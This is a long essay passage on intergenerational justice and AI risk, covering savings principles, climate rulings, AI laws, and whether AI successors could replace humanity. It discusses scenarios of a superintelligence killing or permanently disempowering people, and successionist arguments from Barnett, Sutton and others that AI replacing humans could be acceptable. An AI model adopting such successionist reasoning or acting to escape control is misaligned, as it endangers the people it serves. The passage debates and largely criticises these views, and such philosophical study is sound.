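For Finneron-Burns, the two-point increase in the chance that later generations will exist gives nobody a claim. But people who do live later could object to a principle that allowed their ancestors to leave them under a permanent tyranny. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, she accepts that we can wrong people without harming them, if we ignore the interests of whoever will be in their position. The authority would then owe later people a justification for the world they inherit, whoever they turn out to be.

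## Sharing costs and risks fairly between generations

We may owe later people a justification for the world they inherit. Philosophers of intergenerational justice try to work out what would count as one by asking what one generation may take, risk or leave undone when another bears the harm. The fair choice can differ from the one that produces the most well-being.

Money invested at 3% a year grows about nineteenfold in a century, so if a poor family saves a pound today, its descendants could have nineteen. Even if they are so rich that each pound benefits them only a tenth as much, their total benefit is nearly twice what the family gives up. A government that maximised welfare would therefore press the family to save, even though the family is poorer than its descendants would be. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the badly off, doesn't always prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia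 of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that it can still demand too much of living people, because small benefits to a vast number of later people may outweigh a large sacrifice today.

Principles of fairness limit such demands. They also limit what living people may do to their successors, even for a large overall gain.

### What each generation owes the next

Some philosophers object that people who don't exist can't have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that future people will have rights once they exist, and that our actions now can violate those rights. If someone buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer, the explosion will violate the rights of the people it injures, even though none of them had been born when the bomb was set. This leaves the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices also affect which people will exist. One solution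 is to count people as harmed if we leave them below a certain standard, whether or not they would otherwise have existed. The main disagreement is then about where to set the standard.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. When they decide how much to save for later generations, they know they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. In the later version of his theory, they must choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls called the result the just savings principle.

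Under Rawls's just savings principle, each generation must save towards just institutions while its society is too poor to support them. Once the institutions are secure, people must maintain them and leave at least the equivalent of what they received, but they don't have to make their descendants richer. Permanent disempowerment would therefore clearly breach the principle, even if everyone stayed comfortable. For example, a generation would fail its successors if it left them great wealth but let an AI system replace their courts and elections. However, the principle doesn't define an acceptable level of risk to institutions, and no society can reduce that risk to zero.

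Another standard is having enough for a decent life, which philosophers often define by basic needs such as food and health. On this view, known as sufficientarianism, people below the standard have the most urgent claims, and people above it have weaker claims or none. A collapse that left billions hungry would therefore be a grave injustice to them. Preventing it would matter more than making comfortable people richer, but not necessarily more than feeding people who are hungry now.

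When not everyone can have enough, sufficientarians disagree about whom to help. Some would maximise the number of people who have enough. They would raise 1,000 people from just below that level rather than save 900 from starvation, which seems wrong. A low standard for "enough" also permits very large losses. If people a century from now would otherwise be rich, a catastrophe that destroyed half their wealth might still leave all of them with enough.

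In 1984 the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss proposed that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust, and that each generation must pass the planet on "in no worse condition than it receives it". Living people are beneficiaries of the trust as well as its trustees, so they may use what they inherit. Her three principles, listed in the National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993), are to conserve later people's options, the quality of what they inherit and their access to it. Her *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024) explicitly extends the idea to nuclear weapons, biotechnology, cyber technology and AI.

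Trusteeship sets a demanding standard for existential risk. Natural hazards carry a risk of extinction below about 0.7% a century. If we left behind AI systems with a 10% chance per century of killing or permanently disempowering everyone, that risk would be at least fourteen times the natural risk of extinction. Even if the same systems also made later people much richer, wealth would be poor compensation for a danger that could take away all their options. Under ordinary trust law, a trustee also may not profit by putting the beneficiaries' property at risk.

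### Why each generation passes costs on

However we define a fair inheritance, each generation has a reason to leave less. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *Protecting future generations*, calls this intergenerational buck-passing. Because we come first, we can impose burdens on later people "that they ought not to bear" and deprive them of benefits they ought to have. They can't punish us for this or offer us anything in return for treating them fairly.

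*Why we need future generations* summarises the simplest form of Gardiner's problem, in which generations don't overlap. Suppose that five generations live one after another, and that each can skip a precaution. A generation that skips it gains 3 units of well-being, but every later generation loses 4 as a result.

| Generation | All take the precaution | All skip it | Only this generation takes it |
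| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 | −8 |
| 4 | 0 | −9 | −12 |
| 5 | 0 | −13 | −16 |

Each generation is 3 units better off if it skips the precaution, whatever earlier generations did. Yet every generation except the first would be better off if they all took it. Two neighbours in a similar position could make a deal, or each could retaliate when the other cheated. The second generation can't make a deal with the first, because the damage is done before it could offer one. This can happen without anyone being especially selfish, since the harm to the last generations comes from modest gains by many earlier ones.

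Rawls requires people to choose a rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. In theory, this is a good answer to buck-passing between generations, because a generation that wishes the previous one had taken a precaution can't fairly skip it. But the rule doesn't give anyone a motive to comply.

Gardiner's problem is weaker for near-term dangers because real generations overlap. Anyone who launches a superintelligence in the next few years will probably share the danger with everyone else. Buck-passing better describes slower processes, such as growing dependence on AI systems that become hard to replace only after the people who installed them have died. It can also happen between age groups, as when an early launch of the kind Bostrom considers benefits the old but harms the young.

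### An AI system that pays now and fails later

Suppose a country can hand control of its power grid, payments and food supply to an AI system. Thorough testing would cost 2% of national income for twenty years. If the country skips the testing, the system will work well for sixty years, while people forget how to manage without it. After that, when most of the people who saved the money are dead, there is a 10% chance that the system will lock people out for good and leave them poor and powerless.

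A welfare calculation could favour skipping the tests. If faster growth makes later people 20% better off when nothing goes wrong, and the lockout makes them 80% worse off, their average well-being rises by 10%:

0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.10

The living also gain, so both generations come out ahead on average.

Rawls would still object, because the country is already rich enough to sustain its institutions and is gambling with them to get richer. A sufficientarian would object too, as long as the tests don't push anyone below the standard today. If the 2% would come out of poor people's food budgets, the government should tax somebody else. It is less clear whether the gamble violates the duty to leave the equivalent of what one received, because the average inheritance is larger but there is a one-in-ten chance that later people will inherit far less than their ancestors had. Brown Weiss's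 trustees could not justify the gamble by the average, since they would keep the savings whatever happened.

The country could instead set aside part of the profits. Brown Weiss describes a 2014 case in which India's Supreme Court allowed iron ore mining in the state of Goa only if a trust fund was set up for future generations. The court also ordered experts to recommend a ceiling on how much ore companies could dig each year. A levy on AI profits could build a similar fund, but people locked out of their own payment system might not be able to spend it. The limit on digging is the more useful precedent. For AI, it would mean keeping enough trained staff and manual controls to run essential services without the system.

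### Safety that richer people will enjoy

Suppose living people spend 1% of their income for twenty years on making AI safe, and most of the benefit goes to people a century from now. If incomes grow by 2% a year, those people will be about seven times as rich. Making the poor save for the rich seemed unfair in the family example, and the same complaint might apply here.

But later people will be much richer than us only if no catastrophe happens. Where safety spending makes a difference, they would otherwise have been poor and powerless, or never born. The spending is therefore more like insurance against destitution than a gift to the wealthy. Rawls's principle supports it, even though that principle doesn't require us to make our descendants richer. The sufficientarian standard also supports it if people would survive the catastrophe.

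It still matters who pays, because a flat 1% charge would take food from someone living on $3 a day, while a billionaire would hardly notice it. The government could also borrow the money, so that later, richer generations repay it. If the interest rate and the growth of national income are both 2%, a debt worth 1% of a year's national income today will still be worth 1% in a century, when richer people will find it easier to repay.

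Borrowing would be a fair way to pay for protection against asteroids, because nobody alive created that risk. Borrowing is harder to defend for protection against AI, because living people are building the dangerous systems and taking the early profits. Leaving the bill to their descendants would be another case of buck-passing. If later people also benefit from the technology, they could reasonably pay part of the cost, but not all of it.

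Some losses can't be passed on to later generations. If the authority in the invented decision waits, later people can repay a loan, but they can't give the 310 million who die before the launch their lost chance of treatment. A fair authority that waited would have to do something for the people who would die because of the delay, such as spending much more on ordinary medicine in the meantime.

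### If there are no later people

All these principles concern how well we treat the people who come after us, but extinction leaves nobody to inherit less than a fair share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a theory based on giving people enough may give no reason to prefer a future full of people who have far more than enough to a future with no people.

Suppose that one AI system would kill everyone if it failed, while another would leave humanity alive but permanently poor. If we consider only duties to later generations, the first system is less unfair because it leaves no later people to wrong, but few people would accept this as a reason to choose it.

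Rawls's theory still faces the difficulty. The people who choose the savings rule know that they exist, and for most of his discussion he assumes that the number of future people is fixed. Anyone who exists also knows that earlier generations didn't cause extinction. If their ancestors took an enormous risk and won, they might be glad, since they enjoy the benefits. Asking which rule people would want their predecessors to have followed could therefore be too lenient towards gambles with extinction.

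One reply is that today's children are already a later generation. They would lose most of their lives in an extinction that older people risked for their own benefit. This unfairness doesn't depend on counting people who might never be born. The reply supports caution about an early launch, but it gives no extra weight to the centuries that would be lost.

Another reply is that most dangers don't end in catastrophe. Even with a 10% risk of extinction, there is a 90% chance that later people will exist, and we can wrong them by making them live with the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon has argued that creating or speeding up a mechanism of extinction undermines human security even if extinction never happens. This argument is more convincing for a lasting threat, such as a network of powerful AI systems that could turn on people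 in any year, than for a launch whose danger passes within days, because anyone born after a successful launch would never have been exposed to the danger.

We may also have a duty not to destroy what earlier people built and handed down. That duty would cover extinction, but we would owe it to past and present people rather than to those who might come later.

The limits of fairness are easiest to see if we change what failure means in the invented decision. Suppose that a failed launch leaves everyone alive but permanently poor and powerless, and that births continue at today's rate. Waiting five years cuts the chance of this by two percentage points. In expectation, that spares about 2.6 billion people such a life over the next thousand years, but an additional 120 million or so living people miss the chance of a very long life.

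A sufficientarian would probably wait. A life of 1,400 years is far above any plausible standard of enough, so missing out on it is a weaker complaint than spending one's whole life in poverty and without power. People who die young during the wait have a stronger complaint, but there are far fewer than 2.6 billion of them. If failure means extinction instead, the comparison no longer includes the 2.6 billion. The case for waiting must then rest on living people and the children born before a late launch, or on something other than fairness to later generations.

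### The German climate ruling

Courts have tried to divide a burden between generations mainly in climate change cases. The leading example is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*. Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but left cuts after 2030 largely undecided. People from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal, some of them children, complained that the law did too little.

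The court reasoned that Germany could emit only a fixed further amount of carbon dioxide if it was to keep warming within the limit it had accepted. The more of this budget people used before 2030, the harsher the restrictions that the constitution would force the state to impose afterwards. The court held that one generation may not use up a large part of the budget while bearing little of the effort if that would leave later generations with a "drastic reduction burden". It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how the targets would continue after 2030.

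The complainants won only part of their case. The court based its decision on the future freedom of people who were already alive, and held that unborn generations "do not yet carry any fundamental rights in the present". The state may have a duty to protect them, but they have no enforceable individual rights. The court also found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health, which judges find only if the state does nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate. The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost because Germany's later restrictions would not apply to them.

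Part of the court's reasoning would apply to AI. A young German could argue that handing essential decisions to systems that nobody can remove threatens their own later freedom, and that it is too late to complain once the loss is irreversible. This case would be harder to win than the climate case because scientists can estimate a carbon budget, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much control people can safely give up. In addition, the constitutional article the court relied on for the climate duty protects only animals and the "natural foundations of life", not political institutions.

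Brown Weiss notes that in 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let children sue on behalf of future generations. She counts more than twenty countries whose courts have considered the interests of future generations, and at least 81 whose constitutions mention future generations. These provisions mostly concern the environment and natural resources.

### The International Court of Justice and the United Nations

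In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It describes present generations as "trustees of humanity" who should preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on, an idea close to Brown Weiss's. States must take the interests of future generations into account when they carry out their existing obligations, but fairness between generations only guides how lawyers interpret those obligations and doesn't create new ones.

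The stricter part of the opinion concerns the duty all states already have to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court held that this duty covers global harm as well as cross-border pollution, and that states must meet a stringent standard of care. They have to assess risks, take precautions and consult one another. The duty might cover an AI catastrophe that wrecked the environment, but it would not cover one that took away people's political power and left nature intact.

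United Nations University (2026) regards the opinion in International Court of Justice (2025) as an advance for the rights of future generations. That seems too generous, since the court didn't give them enforceable rights. It said the legal consequences for "peoples and individuals" depend on particular treaties and other legal instruments. It also declined to treat the principle that polluters should pay as part of the applicable law, although a similar principle would be an obvious way to charge AI companies for the dangers they create. The opinion doesn't bind states, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes.

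The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) is a broader promise by world leaders to safeguard later people's "needs and interests". It defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This assumes that they will exist, so the definition is poorly suited to a disaster that would prevent them from being born. The declaration promises to manage the risks of new technologies but never mentions AI or human extinction. *The Pact for the Future* (2024), the main United Nations agreement to which the declaration is attached, does warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks".

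Leaders also took note of a proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations. According to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, which tracks this commitment, officials had prepared the job description by the summer of 2025 but put the appointment on hold because of reforms and a shortage of money. Gardiner would probably not be surprised, since an office for people who can't vote or pay taxes is easy to postpone when budgets are tight.

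### Wales's experiment

Wales has tried the idea for longer than almost any other country. The Welsh parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising later people's ability to meet theirs, and sets seven goals for doing so. The act also created a commissioner who advises public bodies and speaks for future generations.

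The commissioner's office, Future Generations Cymru, is understandably positive about the act. Its *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) says the act helped bring about significant changes, including ambitious transport policies. Its *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports a survey of people and organisations that deal with the office, in which 86% had a positive impression of it and over 80% understood the act well. Neither finding shows that public bodies made different decisions because of the law.

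Outside reviewers are more critical. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, said in 2025 that the act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended", as Audit Wales reports. His staff found good examples, but also public bodies that had given the act little or no explicit thought. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee found slow and mixed progress, low public awareness, and public bodies that still put short-term budget pressures first. The committee also found that the act lacks the power to hold those bodies to account, and called for reform before the 2030 election.

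This suggests that an advisory office has limited influence when following its advice costs money now, though it doesn't prove that the act has failed, since nobody can observe what would have happened in Wales without it. An office meant to protect later people from AI would face stronger pressure, because companies and governments would lose far more by slowing down than a Welsh council loses by changing a transport plan. The office would probably need the power to delay a decision or challenge it in court.

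### Whom AI laws protect

The first American laws on the most advanced AI models are about large disasters, but they don't single out disasters that would affect later generations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

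- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the law close to California's model. It takes effect in January 2027.

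Human extinction would exceed these thresholds, but so would an attack that injured 101 people. The definitions give no extra weight to harm that is permanent or that nobody survives. They also miss some existential catastrophes. If people gradually handed over power to AI systems, with no deaths and no single incident, they could lose control of their future without any event that California's law would count as catastrophic.

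California's definition doesn't say when the victims must have been born. If an engineered virus injured the children of people it infected, those children could presumably count towards the threshold of 50 victims. The law doesn't exclude people born later, but it gives nobody the job of representing them.

European rules cover more kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act defines the systemic risks of general-purpose models to include serious effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole", which could cover a gradual loss of control. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like Rawls's principle, it protects the institutions that later people would inherit. But neither text gives future generations rights of their own or requires developers to assess harm to them separately.

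Legislators could protect future generations without settling whether people who don't yet exist have rights. California, for example, could add the irreversible loss of human control to its list of catastrophic harms and drop the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Living people would have the strongest interest in enforcing this rule, and everyone born after them would also benefit.

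## Deciding whether humanity itself and AI successors count

Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them painfully and too young. Unlike in an extinction, other people will outlive them. Mogensen asks why that should matter so much in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Supporters of the total view answer that the later lives would add well-being. Other philosophers appeal to the living, the dead, humanity's unfinished work or the value of humanity itself. These reasons could hold even if possible people don't count, but some are weaker if AI systems could take our place.

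### Living without successors

Suppose a woman knows that she will live a normal life, and that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses this case to argue that much of what we do depends on other people outliving us. Most of us would care about the asteroid even though we wouldn't be alive to see it hit, so we must care about more than our own experiences.

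In that case, however, everyone she loves also dies early, which would be horrifying by itself. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody's life has to be cut short, but no child has been born for more than twenty-five years and humanity will end when the last people die of old age. He still expects that people in such a world would become apathetic, neglect their institutions and stop believing in the value of many activities.

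A cancer researcher would have an obvious reason to give up, since a cure may be decades away and there would soon be nobody left to help. People who write for later readers, keep up a tradition or work for the survival of a nation would also fail in their aims. Scheffler suspects that even reading novels and eating good meals could seem less worthwhile, because our idea of a good life may assume that such a life is part of a continuing human history. This is the most doubtful part of his case. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, who commented on his lectures, thought people could still care about many things they value for their own sake.

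Scheffler also concludes that our selfishness has limits, because in some respects the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone alive today will die before long, and no government treats this as an emergency, but people in the infertile world would treat the absence of future people as a catastrophe. A sceptic could attribute that reaction to shock, since we grow up expecting to die but don't expect humanity to end. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their projects from the start.

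His evidence is a novel and our guesses about how we would react. But if he is right, even a strict person-affecting view must count harms other than early deaths, because living people would lose much of the point of what they do. How much they would lose depends partly on how long they lived knowing that humanity would end. If a superintelligence killed everyone overnight, nobody would spend years feeling that their work was futile. Very long lives could also soften the loss, since a researcher who expected to live for 1,400 years could hope to finish her work herself.

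### Debts to the dead

On Finneron-Burns's contractualist view, humanity could freely choose to die out without wronging anyone. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that this would wrong the dead. Many of our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and their sacrifices would be less worthwhile if we chose to let humanity die out. They compare this to a trust, in which someone who makes a sacrifice for another person's good entrusts that person with getting as much value from it as possible. The living couldn't cancel this duty even by a unanimous vote, because they owe it to the dead, who have no vote.

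Finneron-Burns, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), objects that "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice is ambiguous, because it could mean getting some of the benefits or all of them. If a woman ruins her health planting an orchard for her descendants and four generations eat from it, they have clearly benefited from her sacrifice, even though the trees could feed a fifth. If the family must get everything it can out of the orchard, it can never stop having children. Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes, without enough support, that existence benefits people. If it doesn't, the fifth generation loses nothing by not being born.

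The argument seems to give us some reason to continue, but probably a weak one. If a woman whose grandparents made great sacrifices for the family line decides not to have children, hardly anyone would accuse her of wronging them. Kaczmarek and Beard could answer that other people will still benefit from what her grandparents did, which would not be true if everyone made the same choice. Even so, the dead would need a very strong claim to outweigh the freedom of everyone alive.

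### Humanity's unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them. Yet in 1978 he wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity has begun long projects it hasn't finished. He regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to develop it into a reason others could share.

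Scheffler mostly wants people to preserve what they value, which they could do in a culture that never changed, whereas Knutzen cares about development. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, while modern science is only a few centuries old, so the most interesting discoveries may still lie ahead. Science is Knutzen's main example because many generations can learn together what no individual could work out alone.

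Ending hunger is more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it is no reason to keep humanity going, since there would be no hunger without people. Knutzen therefore thinks that considerations of justice apply only if we assume that the human story is worth continuing. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to continue it, but this reason would weaken as people finished the work. Someone who thinks that physics will one day be complete needs a different reason to want humanity to survive after that, perhaps an endeavour with no natural end, such as art.

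### The value of humanity itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, defends a reason to prevent extinction that is compatible with the procreation asymmetry. He argues that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, as a great work of art does, and he cites our capacities for language, reason, morality, music and science. We can protect something with this kind of value without wanting more instances of it, so Frick can want humanity to last without wanting a larger population.

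Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that respect for humanity's value must include a reason to create at least some new people. We can preserve the Great Sphinx without making more sphinxes, but humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones.

Frick accepts that very bad future lives could defeat the reason for humanity to continue. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that this creates a problem for every view that counts some further value besides the well-being of future people. He compares extinction through childlessness with a long series of possible futures. The series runs from a future in which every life is just barely not worth living to one in which every life is just barely worth living, and each future differs from its neighbour by a single life.

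Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people will live, that each life counts as +1 or −1, and that humanity's own value is 1 billion. Survival is better than extinction even if bad lives outnumber good ones by 900 million. A defender of final value could avoid this by saying that humanity has its special value only when the lives in it are good overall. But then improving one life could suddenly add a billion units of value, which seems arbitrary. If only well-being counts, the problem disappears, because survival is better exactly when the good in people's lives outweighs the bad.

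Accepting a slightly negative balance of well-being may not be as bad as Fanciullo thinks. People give up some well-being to save a dying language or an ancient temple, and humanity is surely worth at least as much. But it is harder to justify creating people whose lives will be bad for them in order to preserve something else. Counting only well-being also has a problem. In a paper summarised by Queen's University, Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible.

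The table compares a gentle ending, in which everyone freely stops having children, with a case where humanity could survive only in lasting misery.

| Reason to continue | Gentle ending | Survival only in misery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Our projects need successors | The last generations lose much of what makes their activities worthwhile | Little reason to continue, because Scheffler wants later people to flourish |
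| Debts to the dead | The living wrong those who made sacrifices for posterity | No duty to continue, because the sacrifices pay off only in lives worth living |
| Unfinished business | Science and other long endeavours stop early | Little reason to continue, unless important progress is still possible |
| Humanity's final value | Something valuable for its own sake disappears | The badness of the lives outweighs or cancels the reason |

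### If an AI civilisation replaced us

Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that leaves people alive but destroys their ability to reason. Many of us would think humanity had ended, even though the species had survived. This suggests that we value what humans can do more than the species itself. But if humanity consists of certain abilities, it could continue without any humans, for example as a civilisation of AI systems.

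Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, uses this possibility to argue against the usual longtermist case for delaying superintelligence. He accepts that an asteroid that wiped out all life on Earth would destroy an enormous future. But a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and could fill the galaxy with other AI minds. If those minds fared as well as humans would have, someone who gives equal weight to everyone's well-being would have no reason to regard the future as lost.

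Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But they also stand to gain most from AI medicine, and he thinks their interests favour faster development if the risk of extinction is fairly low, such as below 15%. In his view, the usual case for delay therefore depends on a preference for the human species as such. He allows that one could argue for delay by claiming that AI minds would feel nothing or would suffer, but says supporters of delay rarely make that argument in detail.

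We can put his point into the invented decision. Let *V* be the value of the future if humans survive, and let *k* be the fraction of that value that AI successors would achieve if they killed us. Waiting five years cuts the risk by two percentage points, so for later generations it is worth

0.02 × (1 − *k*) × *V*

If the successors' future would be worthless, *k* is 0 and the usual argument applies in full, but if it would be as good as ours, *k* is 1 and later generations give us no reason to wait. With the corrected number of deaths, living people would lose about 130 billion years of life if we waited. If a successful launch would lead to 1 trillion human lives of 70 years each, waiting is still better as long as *k* is below about 0.91.

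Barnett's argument therefore works only if the future of AI successors would be nearly as good as ours, on average across the possibilities. He could point out that their future might also be much better. If it had a 10% chance of being ten times as good as ours and a 90% chance of being worthless, the expected value of *k* would be exactly 1.

### Why AI successors might be a poor replacement

AI systems may not feel anything. Many people who expect them to be conscious accept functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is false, a galaxy full of AI systems might contain nothing that was good or bad for anyone. If AI systems can feel, a civilisation that relied on billions of copied workers might make them suffer. That could be far worse than an empty universe, in which case *k* would be negative.

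In the online discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one contributor argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not try to make humans or AI systems happy. Even people who want a flourishing AI civilisation would therefore need to work out how to give AI the right goals first. Another contributor replies that such a system might still look after its own well-being. That is possible, but successors that took over by force would probably not be typical of possible AI minds. A system that killed eight billion people to get what it wanted would have shown little concern for others, possibly including other AI systems.

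Barnett's comparison also leaves out the AI minds that humans might create if they survived. People could take the time to find out what makes such minds flourish and then create many of them. *V* would then include happy AI systems as well as happy humans, and would be much harder for successors that had killed us to match.

None of these replies would help if we somehow knew that the successors would flourish, but killing eight billion people would still wrong those people. Barnett compares AI replacement with one generation succeeding another. But children don't normally kill their parents, and most parents want their children to outlive them. If an army killed everyone in a country and then raised happy families there, their happiness would not excuse the killings.

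AI successors could also preserve some, but not all, of what the dead and the living cared about. A mathematician might be glad to know that AI systems would continue her work, but a doctor who had spent her life trying to cure a human disease would find little comfort in a civilisation with no human patients.

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is bad too. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks extinction through AI would be horrendous. Knowing that everyone was about to die could also cause a kind of despair that ordinary disasters don't, because nobody could take comfort in knowing that others would carry on.

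If a superintelligence used honest, sound arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, the outcome would be bad only on further-loss views, unless the last people suffered. Some philosophers, including David Benatar, think the world would be better without humans, but most who hold this view reject killing as a way to achieve that.

Torres also warns that people who agree that "human extinction" should be prevented may mean different things by the term. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. On that definition, a takeover by flourishing AI systems might not count as human extinction even if every member of *Homo sapiens* died.

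### Animals and the full list of losses

If farmed animals' lives are bad overall, human survival harms them on an enormous scale for as long as people keep farming them. A successful superintelligence might reduce this harm by making good substitutes for meat, or increase it by helping people take animal farming to other planets. Humans threaten wild animals by destroying their habitats, but they are also the only species that could stop a large asteroid. Nobody knows whether wild animals' lives are good on balance, so it is unclear whether more habitat would benefit them.

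The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children for the sake of the rest of nature. But people can reform or abolish animal farming without ending humanity, so concern for farmed animals is a much better reason to change how people eat than to let a superintelligence kill everyone.

In every column of the next table, all humans have died early. The columns differ only in what exists afterwards.

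| Who or what is at stake | No successors | Unfeeling AI successors | Flourishing AI successors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alive at the time | Lose the rest of their lives | Lose the rest of their lives | Lose the rest of their lives |
| Possible human generations | Never live, which is a loss if possible people count | Never live, which is a loss if possible people count | Never live, but the total view counts the AI lives in their place |
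| People who died earlier | Their sacrifices bring no further benefit | Their works may survive, with nobody to enjoy them | Their works may find a new audience, but their human heirs are gone |
| Humanity's final value | Lost | Lost, unless abilities without feeling are enough | Lost if humanity means the species, partly preserved if it means our abilities |
| Unfinished science | Stops | May continue, but nobody experiences the discoveries | Continues |
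| Possible AI minds | Never exist | Have no well-being to gain or lose | Gain good lives |
| Farmed animals | Farming ends | Farming probably ends | Farming probably ends |
| Wild animals | May gain room, depending on what killed the humans | May die if machines cover the land | Depends on how the successors treat them |

### The dispute over successionism

Some people welcome the idea of AI replacing us. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. When asked about AI causing human extinction, he said extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back. Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, argues that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay attached to the human form. Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, reportedly described digital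 life as the "natural and desirable next step".

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety collects these statements in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He defines successionism as the belief that AIs should replace humans, and distinguishes two routes to it. Accelerationists such as Verdon want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, and could favour replacement if AI systems turned out to be happier than humans and to need fewer resources to stay happy.

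Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous because they are more influential and sound more compassionate. He cites estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because they think AI would be fitter to survive. These figures are not survey results. Hendrycks also lists personal and professional ties between senior staff at AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Such ties are poor evidence of what anyone would do if human survival were at stake, and he accepts that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

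Hendrycks's more plausible worry is about less extreme choices. If voters decided that humans should keep control of every part of society, a utilitarian at an AI company might think this would sacrifice an enormous amount of AI well-being, and might release systems capable of taking control. Hendrycks quotes the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism an insider threat and suggests that the US government may eventually need to block it.

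Hendrycks also criticises Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who discuss a compromise in which AI systems with a huge capacity for well-being receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium, but it would be vast if people settled space. 0.01% of the 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster (Bostrom's 2003 figure) is a billion stars. The more serious problem is that humans could not defend their share if the AI systems later tried to take it.

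*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* includes conflicting views on how fair Hendrycks's charge is. One contributor observes that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AI systems might have no well-being or might suffer. The same contributor complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, and that a slave owner could have dismissed the equal worth of slaves for the same reason.

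Hendrycks is right that the total view would recommend replacement under some assumptions about AI minds. Those assumptions are so uncertain that there is good reason not to let anyone act on the total view alone. But this doesn't show that most utilitarians at AI companies would risk extinction, and many of them became interested in AI because they wanted to prevent extinction. In November, Williams (2026) accused effective altruism of being too open to handing the future to AI and called for humanists to take the lead, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

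### Eigenism

As an alternative to utilitarianism, Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that we should weight each individual's well-being by how closely that individual is connected to us. An agent then tries to maximise

*S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + *c*₃*w*₃ + …

where *w* is how well each individual is doing and *c* is that individual's connection to the agent. A pure egoist gives a weight of 1 to themselves and 0 to everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone a weight of 1. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that a parent may save their own child before two strangers without treating the strangers as worthless.

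He measures connection by how much of the agent's identity another individual carries, including memories, values and shared history. If many individuals carry the same piece of information, each gets only a share of the credit for it. A close friend who remembers years of private conversations therefore has a strong connection, while a machine that only speaks the same language has a very weak one.

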